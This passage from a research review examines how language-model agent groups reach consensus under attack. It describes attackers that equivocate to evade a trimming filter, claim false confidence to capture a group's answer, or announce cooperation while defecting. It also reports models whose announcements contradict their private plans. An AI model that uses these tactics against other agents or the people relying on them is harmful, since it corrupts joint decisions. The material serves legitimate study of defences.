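Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical safeguard could help. Each group had 15 benign agents and a varying number of attackers. The benign agents ran Llama-3.2-3B, a still smaller model. The agents again chose whole numbers from 0 to 50, but they exchanged only the numbers, without reasons, and did not vote on when to stop. Some attackers pushed towards 50 and others towards 0 to split the group. After a fixed number of rounds, the researchers checked whether all benign agents held the same number.

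With 15 benign agents, the 3t + 1 bound allows up to seven attackers, but groups with far fewer often failed to agree. The table gives the share of trials that ended in agreement at three values of the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words.

| Temperature | No attackers | 2 attackers | 4 attackers | 2 attackers, with filter | 4 attackers, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
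| 0.3 | 80% | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 10% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

These failures don't contradict the bound, because the agents were not following a protocol built to meet it. More rounds did not reliably increase agreement. With two attackers, unfiltered groups agreed in 40% of trials after 10 rounds, 70% after 20 and 20% after 30.

Such swings are unsurprising with only ten trials per setting. If all ten trials succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate still extends down to 72%. The main comparison used 30 trials per setting. Berdoz and colleagues ran 25 games for each number of attackers, and 13 successes in 25 games would give an interval from about 34% to 70%.

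The filter in the last two columns is a short program that removes the t highest and t lowest of the latest numbers before a benign agent reads them. Dolev and colleagues' method for approximate agreement begins the same way, but here a language model decides what to do with the remaining numbers.

Suppose t = 1, A and B hold 20, C and D hold 21, and X sends everyone 50. The average of the five numbers is 26.4, far above anything a benign agent proposed. The filter removes the 50 and one of the 20s. The remaining numbers, 20, 21 and 21, average about 20.7.

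In the main comparison, groups with the filter agreed almost every time, even with more attackers than the bound allows. But these attackers were easy to filter out, because their prompt steered them towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes numbers, and they had no information about the filter.

An attacker could evade it by sending values within the benign agents' range. Suppose the attacker, X, sends 20 to A and B and 21 to C and D, and each benign agent moves to the whole number nearest the average of the values it keeps.

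| Agents | Numbers received, including their own | Numbers kept | Average | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 20, 20, 20, 21, 21 | 20, 20, 21 | 20.3 | 20 |
| C and D | 20, 20, 21, 21, 21 | 20, 21, 21 | 20.7 | 21 |

No agent changes its number, so X can keep the group split indefinitely without sending an extreme number. If the agents could use fractions, the gap would shrink in every round. Anand and Pappas correctly reason that whole numbers less than 1 apart must be equal, but rounding can keep the numbers from getting that close.

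This attack requires equivocation, which means sending different numbers to different agents. In both studies, every agent sent the same number to all the others. All benign agents then keep much the same numbers, and a fixed rule can bring them to agreement. Language models don't apply a fixed rule, so X might still prevent agreement by backing whichever number has less support. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker whose numbers stay within the honest range could get past the filter, but they did not test one.

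The filter also helped when the group contained no attackers. In one test, the program always removed six numbers from each end of the list, even though the group contained at most four attackers. Agreement rose to 100% in all three cases tested, from 60% with no attackers, 30% with two and 20% with four. In the group without attackers, the filter left each agent only two or three numbers from the middle of the list. The language model therefore had little left to choose from, and a program that always picked the middle number could have made the remaining choice.

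The filter made little difference in a network where some pairs of agents had no direct link. Unfiltered groups there already agreed most of the time with up to four attackers, the theoretical limit for that network. Anand and Pappas attribute this to the network's many links. The number of links can't be the whole explanation, because unfiltered groups often failed in the complete network, which has more links.

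### Two meanings of "valid consensus"

Anand and Pappas call an outcome valid if all benign agents end with the same number, whatever it is. The table shows how both studies' definitions classify the same outcomes.

| State at the end | Berdoz and colleagues | Anand and Pappas |
|---|---|---|
| All benign agents hold 17, one of them started with it, and enough agents vote to stop | valid | valid |
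| The same, but too few agents vote to stop | no consensus | valid |
| All benign agents hold 15, none of them started with it, and enough agents vote to stop | invalid | valid |
| Benign agents hold different numbers | invalid or no consensus | invalid |

A group whose agents always said 25 would score 100% under the second definition, but would succeed under the first only if some benign agent had started with 25. A filter that steers agents towards the middle can easily lead them to a number no agent started with, so its score of about 100% is not comparable with the 41.6% in the other study.

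Neither study tests the consistency condition, because both draw the starting numbers at random, and even in a group of four the chance that all the numbers match is 1 in 132,651. A direct test would give every benign agent the same starting number, such as 17, and check whether attackers could persuade any of them to abandon it.

### Trusting an agent's stated confidence

Other researchers have tested defences on questions with a correct answer, where a group can also judge a message by its content. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, present a method called CP-WBFT that gives more weight to confident agents. An agent's confidence is either a number from 0 to 1 that the agent writes next to its answer, or a small classifier's estimate of whether the answer is right, based on the model's internal activations.

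Each agent then adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident. Finally, the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and breaks ties by number of supporters.

Zheng and colleagues tested groups of seven agents in which six were "Byzantine". With the classifier, the group chose correctly on all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions, regardless of how the agents were linked. With stated confidence, it chose correctly on nine or ten of the mathematics questions but only two to four of the safety questions.

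The six "Byzantine" agents out of seven were only weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-4o mini, that followed the protocol and reported their confidence honestly. By the 1982 definition, all seven agents were benign, whereas six faulty agents would have far exceeded the classical limit of one third. The researchers had also picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. Even so, in the mathematics tests with stated confidence, 59–70% of the individual answers were right before the agents exchanged anything, so more than half of the "Byzantine" agents' answers were correct.

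An attacker that lies about its confidence can take over the whole group:

| Agent | Answer | Stated confidence | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 0.9 | 17 |
| B | 42 | 0.8 | 17 |
| C | 42 | 0.7 | 17 |
| X | 17 | 1.0 | 17 |

The four agents agree, but on the attacker's answer, although all three benign agents began with 42. This violates consistency.

Lee and colleagues make this objection and propose that the recipient should judge each message. In their method, *Self-Anchored Consensus*, every agent scores its own answer and each answer it receives. It drops up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it allows for. It then writes a new answer based on its old one and the answers it kept, and repeats the process. In the example, A might give its own 42 a score of 0.9 and X's 17 a score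 of 0.2. With F = 1, A would drop X's answer, and X could prevent this only by making a more convincing case for 17.

Dropping messages can disconnect a sparse network. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require that, of any two separate sets of agents, at least one contains an agent with at least F + 1 neighbours outside its own set. Information can then still spread after each agent drops the messages of F neighbours. The condition does not ensure that the scores are right.

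The two methods produced very different results when attackers claimed a confidence of 1.0. The table shows the accuracy of the stronger benign agents before and after six rounds, in groups of seven where every pair of agents was linked. The first three groups each had four strong agents, two weaker benign agents and one attacker, and the last had four strong agents and three attackers.

| Questions | Strong model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
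|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

These results settle the dispute over *stated* confidence, because one false number from one attacker was enough to ruin a group's answers. They are weaker evidence against the classifier, because an attacker can't fake a reading of its internal activations just by writing a different number. But the classifier requires someone trustworthy to have access to every agent's internal activations. Commercial models usually don't offer that access, and a group whose agents have different owners can't rely on it.

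Self-Anchored Consensus limited the damage, but in all four tests the strong agents would have done slightly better if they had ignored every other agent. In the last test, the four GPT-5.6 Sol agents answered every problem correctly before the exchange. They were a majority of the seven agents, so a vote without discussion would also have been right every time.

In a larger test on 500 mathematics problems with two small open-weight models, discussion raised the stronger agents' accuracy from 68% to 72% and the weaker agents' from 42% to 55%. This improvement requires many calls to a language model. Seven agents make 91 calls over six rounds, because each makes one call for its initial answer and then two per round, one to score and one to rewrite.

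Lee and colleagues identify overconfidence as the method's main weakness, because an agent that is sure of a wrong answer may score the right answers low and drop them. The attackers in their tests were also simple. They repeated answers that a weaker model had produced earlier and did not respond to what the other agents wrote. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a trimming filter, CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus in one number game. None of the three restored agreement against an attacker trained to persuade, although the trimming filter helped somewhat.

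### A panel of evaluators

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which one group of agents, the *workers*, answer a question independently. A separate group, the *evaluators*, then score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own reasoning. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer and selects the answer with the highest combined score.

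DecentLLMs combines the evaluators' scores using the *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all the scores, because a few attackers could distort an average. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give an answer 70, 75 and 80 and two attackers give it 0, the average is 45 but the median is 70.

The evaluators also need to agree on which answer won. They exchange their scores through a classical broadcast protocol, which ensures that all benign evaluators receive the same scores even if an attacker equivocates by trying to send different scores to different evaluators. Each benign evaluator then does the same calculation and gets the same winner. Agreement therefore doesn't depend on the language models, which affect only how good the chosen answer is. CP-WBFT and Self-Anchored Consensus have no such step to guard against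 equivocation.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 multiple-choice questions. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others approve it by a two-thirds or a simple majority. They did not run those systems in full but assumed that each leader proposes an answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, so the comparison mainly shows that the top-ranked answer is better than a middling one.

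The speed advantage of DecentLLMs is better supported. A system with a leader must start again whenever the leader is an attacker, which can happen several times in a row. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of attackers, while the other systems took longer with each additional attacker.

Jo and Park also tested one question with eight honest evaluators and a growing number of attackers, which gave full marks to a corrupt worker and zero to the honest ones. An honest worker's answer won with up to six attackers, but the corrupt worker's answer won with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. Each evaluator pulls the geometric median towards its own scores with equal force. Eight honest evaluators whose scores differ on five criteria pull in slightly different directions, so their combined pull can be weaker than that of seven attackers with identical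 scores, which all pull towards one point.

Honest evaluators disagreed widely. One correct answer got scores from 19 to 100 and a combined score of 55.6, while a wrong one got 83.0. The corrupt answers were easy to recognize because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. A false answer written to look plausible would be a harder test. Jo and Park suggest that several rounds of debate might bring the honest evaluators' scores closer together in that case.

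### Larger groups and stronger models

When no agent is lying, better models reach agreement much more often. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) had groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents choose between 0 and 1 while exchanging messages only with their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time. This task is easier than agreeing on one of 51 numbers, and because any common choice counted, agents that always chose 0 would also have succeeded.

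Weaker models still struggled with larger groups. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of the small cases, but its success fell to near zero with 100 agents. In the transcripts that Grötschla and colleagues read, some groups settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents followed a strategy they had never told the others about. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours told them, including mistakes.

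AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* reports that researchers at the University of Konstanz found that AI agents reached consensus much as people do, but on a considerably larger scale.

How much the agents tell each other also matters. *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (Gao, 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models and three Claude 5.5 models on staffing decisions. In one task, four agents each held a private fact about the coming week and had ten rounds to estimate how many workers three jobs would need. Gao scored accuracy and agreement separately. A group was accurate if its median estimate for every job was within one worker of the right answer, and it agreed if its members' estimates for each job differed by at most one worker.

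When the agents explained their estimates, 92% of the groups were both accurate and in agreement, compared with 3% when they exchanged only numbers. In a harder task, six agents had to notice that two facts described the same contract and that another contract had been cancelled. With explanations, 68% of the groups had an accurate median, but only 38% were also in agreement. An accurate median would be enough for a manager who needs one number, but not for a pack whose members each act on their own estimate. Gao never asked the agents to agree, so the figures don't show how often they would have failed to agree if they had tried.

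Results differed greatly between models. On the harder task with explanations, groups running Claude Sonnet 5.5 were accurate and in agreement in all 40 runs, compared with 5 of 40 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol usually reached agreement in a game that made agreement an explicit goal. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and gave them up to 50 rounds to choose the same colour, red or blue. Half of the agents earned 20 pence if everyone chose red and 15 if everyone chose blue. The other half had the opposite preference, and nobody earned anything without unanimity. GPT-5.6 Sol reached unanimity in 129 of 180 games. In the same six settings, six older open-weight models together did so in 2 of 1,080 games.

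The table shows how many of 30 games GPT-5.6 Sol won in each setting.

| Network | No messages | Messages to neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents with many links | 28 | 30 |
| Local groups with some long-distance links | 23 | 30 |
| Nine tight clusters of four | 0 | 18 |

Without messages, agents could see only their neighbours' colours. An agent in an all-red cluster would see a red majority and stay red, even if the next cluster had settled on blue. Messages helped because GPT-5.6 Sol agents described what their own neighbours were doing, so agents could learn about other clusters.

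Jones and colleagues attribute the model's success partly to its readiness to give up its preferred colour and follow the majority of its neighbours. These games had no attackers, but agents that follow an apparent majority so readily may also be easier to mislead, because an attacker can report support for a colour that few agents have chosen.

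## Language-model agents that must act together on false signals

Unlike the number and colour games, the Stag Hunt, a standard game for studying trust, penalises an agent that tries to agree and fails. In *The Stag Hunt*, Skyrms (2001) traces the game to a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, but any of them may run off after a passing hare. In Skyrms's two-player version, hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other player does. Hunting the stag pays a player 4 if the other player also hunts it, and 0 otherwise.

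Both players hunting the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the other player joins with probability above 3/4. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either should therefore hunt hares. Skyrms adds that trust is harder to achieve in a large group if everyone has to join.

### What a failed hunt costs

Two studies from 2026 had language models play a Stag Hunt with more than two players. In the main game of El Mir and colleagues, each of four players gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, and a player who hunts a hare gets 3. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) focuses on groups of five, in which the stag hunt succeeds if at least three players join it. Each stag hunter then gets 4, and a player who hunts a hare gets 2. In both games, a player who hunts the stag without enough partners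 gets 0. The table shows the players' combined payoffs.

| Players who hunt the stag | Group total, four players, all needed | Group total, five players, three needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 40 | 18 |
| 5 | – | 20 |

Every player who joins a failed hunt costs the group one hare, so the worst result is to fall one hunter short.

The payoffs also determine how much trust a player needs. In the four-player game, the stag is the better choice if the probability that all three others join is above 30%. If they decide independently, each must be at least 67% likely to join. In the five-player game, the probability that at least two of the other four join must be above 50%, so each needs to be only about 39% likely to join.

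### Why one word can help

El Mir and colleagues let each player announce one word to the others before acting. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* because they don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners can still learn from them when the speaker has no reason to mislead. Players have no such reason here, because one who intends to take a hare gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by announcing "stag".

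The economist Robert Aumann pointed out that a small change in the payoffs removes this assurance. If a hare is worth slightly more when the other player hunts the stag, each player wants the other to hunt the stag, and so has a reason to announce "stag" whatever they intend to do. The announcement then carries no information. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested this with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair could send a message. Those who announced the risky action took it 94% of the time, and both players took it in 86% of cases, compared with 19% without messages. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, an announcement of the risky action led to joint success only 46% of the time.

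Language models also benefit from announcements. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) used the same payoffs as El Mir and colleagues, but with no attacker. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, but one word from each player raised the cooperation rate to 96.7%. Groups made of two pairs, each from a single model family, reached 52.2% without messages. Copies of one model may not need messages. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ten copies of a small model settled on the stag without them, even though all ten had to join and each gave up a safe payoff of 12 if the attempt failed.

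### An attacker that announces "stag"

El Mir and colleagues then replaced one of the four players with a fixed script that always announced "stag" and always hunted a hare. The other players saw all earlier words, actions and payoffs, but nobody told them the group contained an attacker. Each condition had 20 games of five rounds.

All four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds without an attacker and in 0% with one. The 0% follows from the rules, since the hunt needs four players and only three were benign. The result would have been the same if the attacker had truthfully announced "hare", whichever models were used.

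The benign players' choices are more informative. The table gives the share that hunted the stag.

| Attackers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One, always hunts a hare | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two, always hunt hares | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One, hunts a hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

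With one constant attacker, nearly all benign players acted together in round 1 and missed the 3 points each could have earned by hunting a hare. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted only hares in every game they played as benign agents, while Qwen switched permanently to hares in only 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The attacker replaced only one of these four models, so every group still had at least one model that tended to withdraw and one that tended to persist.

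The models that withdrew earned an average of 2.42 per round, about the best a player could do after trusting the attacker once, since four hares in five rounds average 2.4. The models that persisted earned 0.45, so they took a hare in only 15% of rounds. They had evidence that they should not trust the attacker. In one game, Qwen wrote in its round 5 reasoning that the attacker had hunted hares throughout, but it treated the attacker's repeated friendly words as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted the stag again.

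El Mir and colleagues describe withdrawing and persisting as stable types, which fits Mixtral and Qwen in every group they tested but does not fit GPT-4o. GPT-4o withdrew permanently in all 27 benign games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six. In 12 of the four-player games, it had already chosen a hare in round 1, before anyone had betrayed it.

Withdrawing is also not always the better response. In the last row of the table, the attacker hunts a hare only half the time. If the three benign players always hunted the stag, they would succeed in half the rounds and average 5 each, compared with the 3 they could get from hares. They actually averaged 2.37, because some withdrew while others kept trying. After a single betrayal, a player can't tell which attacker it faces. El Mir and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative may make them easier to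 exploit, but acknowledge that their models differ in too many other ways to test this.

### Limits that agents know about

Cooperation can also collapse without an attacker. El Mir and colleagues restricted which words each player could see. In a ring, each player saw only the words of two neighbours. In a star, the hub player saw every word, and the others saw only the hub's. Some groups' prompts described these limits, and others' did not. The table shows how often all four players hunted the stag.

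| Words each player could see | Prompt described the limits | Prompt left them out |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the hub's (star) | 0% | 80% |

The missing words did little harm, since players in the ring cooperated perfectly when they didn't know a word was missing. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that players who know of the limits worry about what the unseen players intend. That worry is reasonable in a game where one doubter can ruin the hunt and the plan is not common knowledge.

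However, the two kinds of prompt differed in other ways. The prompt that described the limits also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompt left out the number of players and removed hidden players' past actions from the history, so a player could not see that a hidden partner had hunted a hare. Wording alone seems to have mattered a good deal, because success rose from 70% to 100% even where every player saw every word. A fair test would add or remove only a single sentence about visibility.

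El Mir and colleagues also placed the constant attacker in a star network, and concluded that the attacker and the restricted communication amplify each other's effects. Their figures give little support for this. Benign players hunted the stag 13% of the time when the attacker was the hub and 28% when the hub was benign. In a star without any attacker, the figure was 24%, so the restriction accounts for most of the decline. Benign players also earned more with the attacker at the hub (2.6 per round) than when everyone saw every message (1.5), because distrust kept more of them out of a hunt that could not succeed.

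### Inverted actions

Liu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, in groups of two, three or five copies of the same model. The agents spoke in a fixed order. Each reported its choice, its confidence and a one-sentence reason, and later speakers saw these reports.

A program inverts the choices of some agents, and Liu and colleagues call these agents corrupted. If a corrupted agent A chooses the stag, the program changes the choice to a hare, has the same model write a reason for hunting hares, and shows the new report to B. The hare also becomes A's actual action in the game. The program records A's original choice, so the researchers can calculate success in two ways.

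| Groups of five, three stag hunters needed | 20% corrupted | 80% corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Success based on the actions that counted | 97% | 12% |
| Success based on the original choices | 97% | 78% |

Most of the fall to 12% is arithmetic. If all five agents choose the stag, two inversions leave three stag hunters, which is still enough. Three inversions leave only two, so the hunt fails however well the agents cooperate. At 80% corruption, the program inverts four agents' choices, so the few successes required at least two of those agents to choose a hare, which the program then changed to a stag.

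The drop from 97% to 78% suggests that the agents also changed their behaviour. An agent that had seen only stag reports was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose the stag than one that had seen none. Liu and colleagues also compared the choices with a simple rule, under which an agent hunts the stag if the share of stag reports so far in the round is high enough to make the hunt worthwhile. The rule matched 83% of 2,852 choices, though only 62% of Llama's. A high match is not very surprising when most reports and choices are "stag", and it does not show that the models calculate this share.

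The agents would have done better to trust the group less. Benign agents earned an average of 1.70 with 60% corruption and 1.44 with 80%. Hunting hares every time would have guaranteed them 2. If the game had carried out everyone's original choices, they would have earned 3.22 and 3.03, respectively.

Those higher figures do not show what would have happened without corruption, because later agents had already reacted to the inverted reports. Liu and colleagues also did not run groups of five with no corrupted agents. The main limitation is that the program always changed the report and the action together, so the study can't separate their effects. Liu and colleagues point out that this would take a condition in which the program changes only the report.

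In a matched set of games of various sizes, 82% of hunts succeeded in the first round when corrupted agents' choices were replaced with random ones, compared with 61% when their choices were inverted. The difference had vanished by the third round. Random choices should do less damage at first because they match the original half the time. However, this comparison also changed reports and actions together.

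### Agreement without success, and success without agreement

Agreement concerns only the benign agents, but both studies measure success by whether enough players hunt the stag, counting attackers or corrupted agents as players. The same outcome can therefore be a success by one measure and a failure by the other.

| Example | Benign agents' actions | Agreement | Successful hunt | Their payoffs |
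|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four needed, attacker hunts a hare | stag, stag, stag | yes | no | 0, 0, 0 |
| The same, after one benign agent withdraws | stag, stag, hare | no | no | 0, 0, 3 |
| The same, after all withdraw | hare, hare, hare | yes | no | 3, 3, 3 |
| Three needed, corrupted agent ends up with a hare | stag, stag, stag, hare | no | yes | 4, 4, 4, 2 |

A low success rate therefore does not show that benign agents failed to agree, and neither does the share of stag choices. If 50% of choices were stag, half the groups might have all hunted the stag and half all hunted hares, or every group might have split. Splits are likely in El Mir and colleagues' game because the models react differently to betrayal, but counting how often all three benign agents made the same choice would measure agreement directly.

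The limit for partial agreement, n ≥ k + t, also shows which of these tests a group could reasonably pass. With one attacker, El Mir and colleagues' groups had three benign agents, but the limit requires five. The groups of five in Liu and colleagues' study met the limit only when one agent was corrupted, and 97% of hunts then succeeded.

### A false message or a false action

The two studies also test different kinds of fault. El Mir and colleagues' attacker lies about what it will do. In Liu and colleagues' study, the public report always matches the action that counts, so a listener that believes the report is right about whether the speaker will help with the hunt. The report misrepresents only the model's original choice, and the reason given for the action is made up.

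| Public message | Action that counts | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "stag" | hare | El Mir and colleagues' attacker |
| "hare" | hare | Liu and colleagues' corrupted agent that originally chose the stag |
| "stag" | stag | Liu and colleagues' corrupted agent that originally chose a hare |
| "hare" | stag | neither study |

The last row would isolate the effect of a false message. Suppose all four players must join, and X announces "hare" but hunts the stag. The hunt succeeds if the others ignore the message and fails if they believe it and withdraw. This would be a purely communicative attack, like the ones Mao and colleagues tested their protocol against.

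Uncompromised agents can also make false announcements. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games, using announcements the researchers had written on each model's behalf. The models chose a different action from the one announced in 56.6% of scenarios, but they had not chosen to make those promises.

In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) had models write their own announcements. Each model in a group of five wrote a private plan, then announced an action in turn, and finally acted. The plans make it possible to tell lies from changes of mind. An agent that plans to take a hare but announces "stag" is lying, whereas one that plans and announces the stag but switches after reading the other announcements has changed its mind. In the games where models most often acted against their announcements, more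 than 90% of those broken announcements had contradicted the private plan. For GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group, the figure was only 4.5%.

The game closest to the Stag Hunt in that experiment is Weakest Link, in which effort is costly and the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes. Claude Opus 4.6 acted as it had announced in all 1,000 cases. GPT-5.2 went against 57% of its announcements in the first round and 11% in the last. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, it went against 96.7%. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to how far other agents can rely on its announcements in another.
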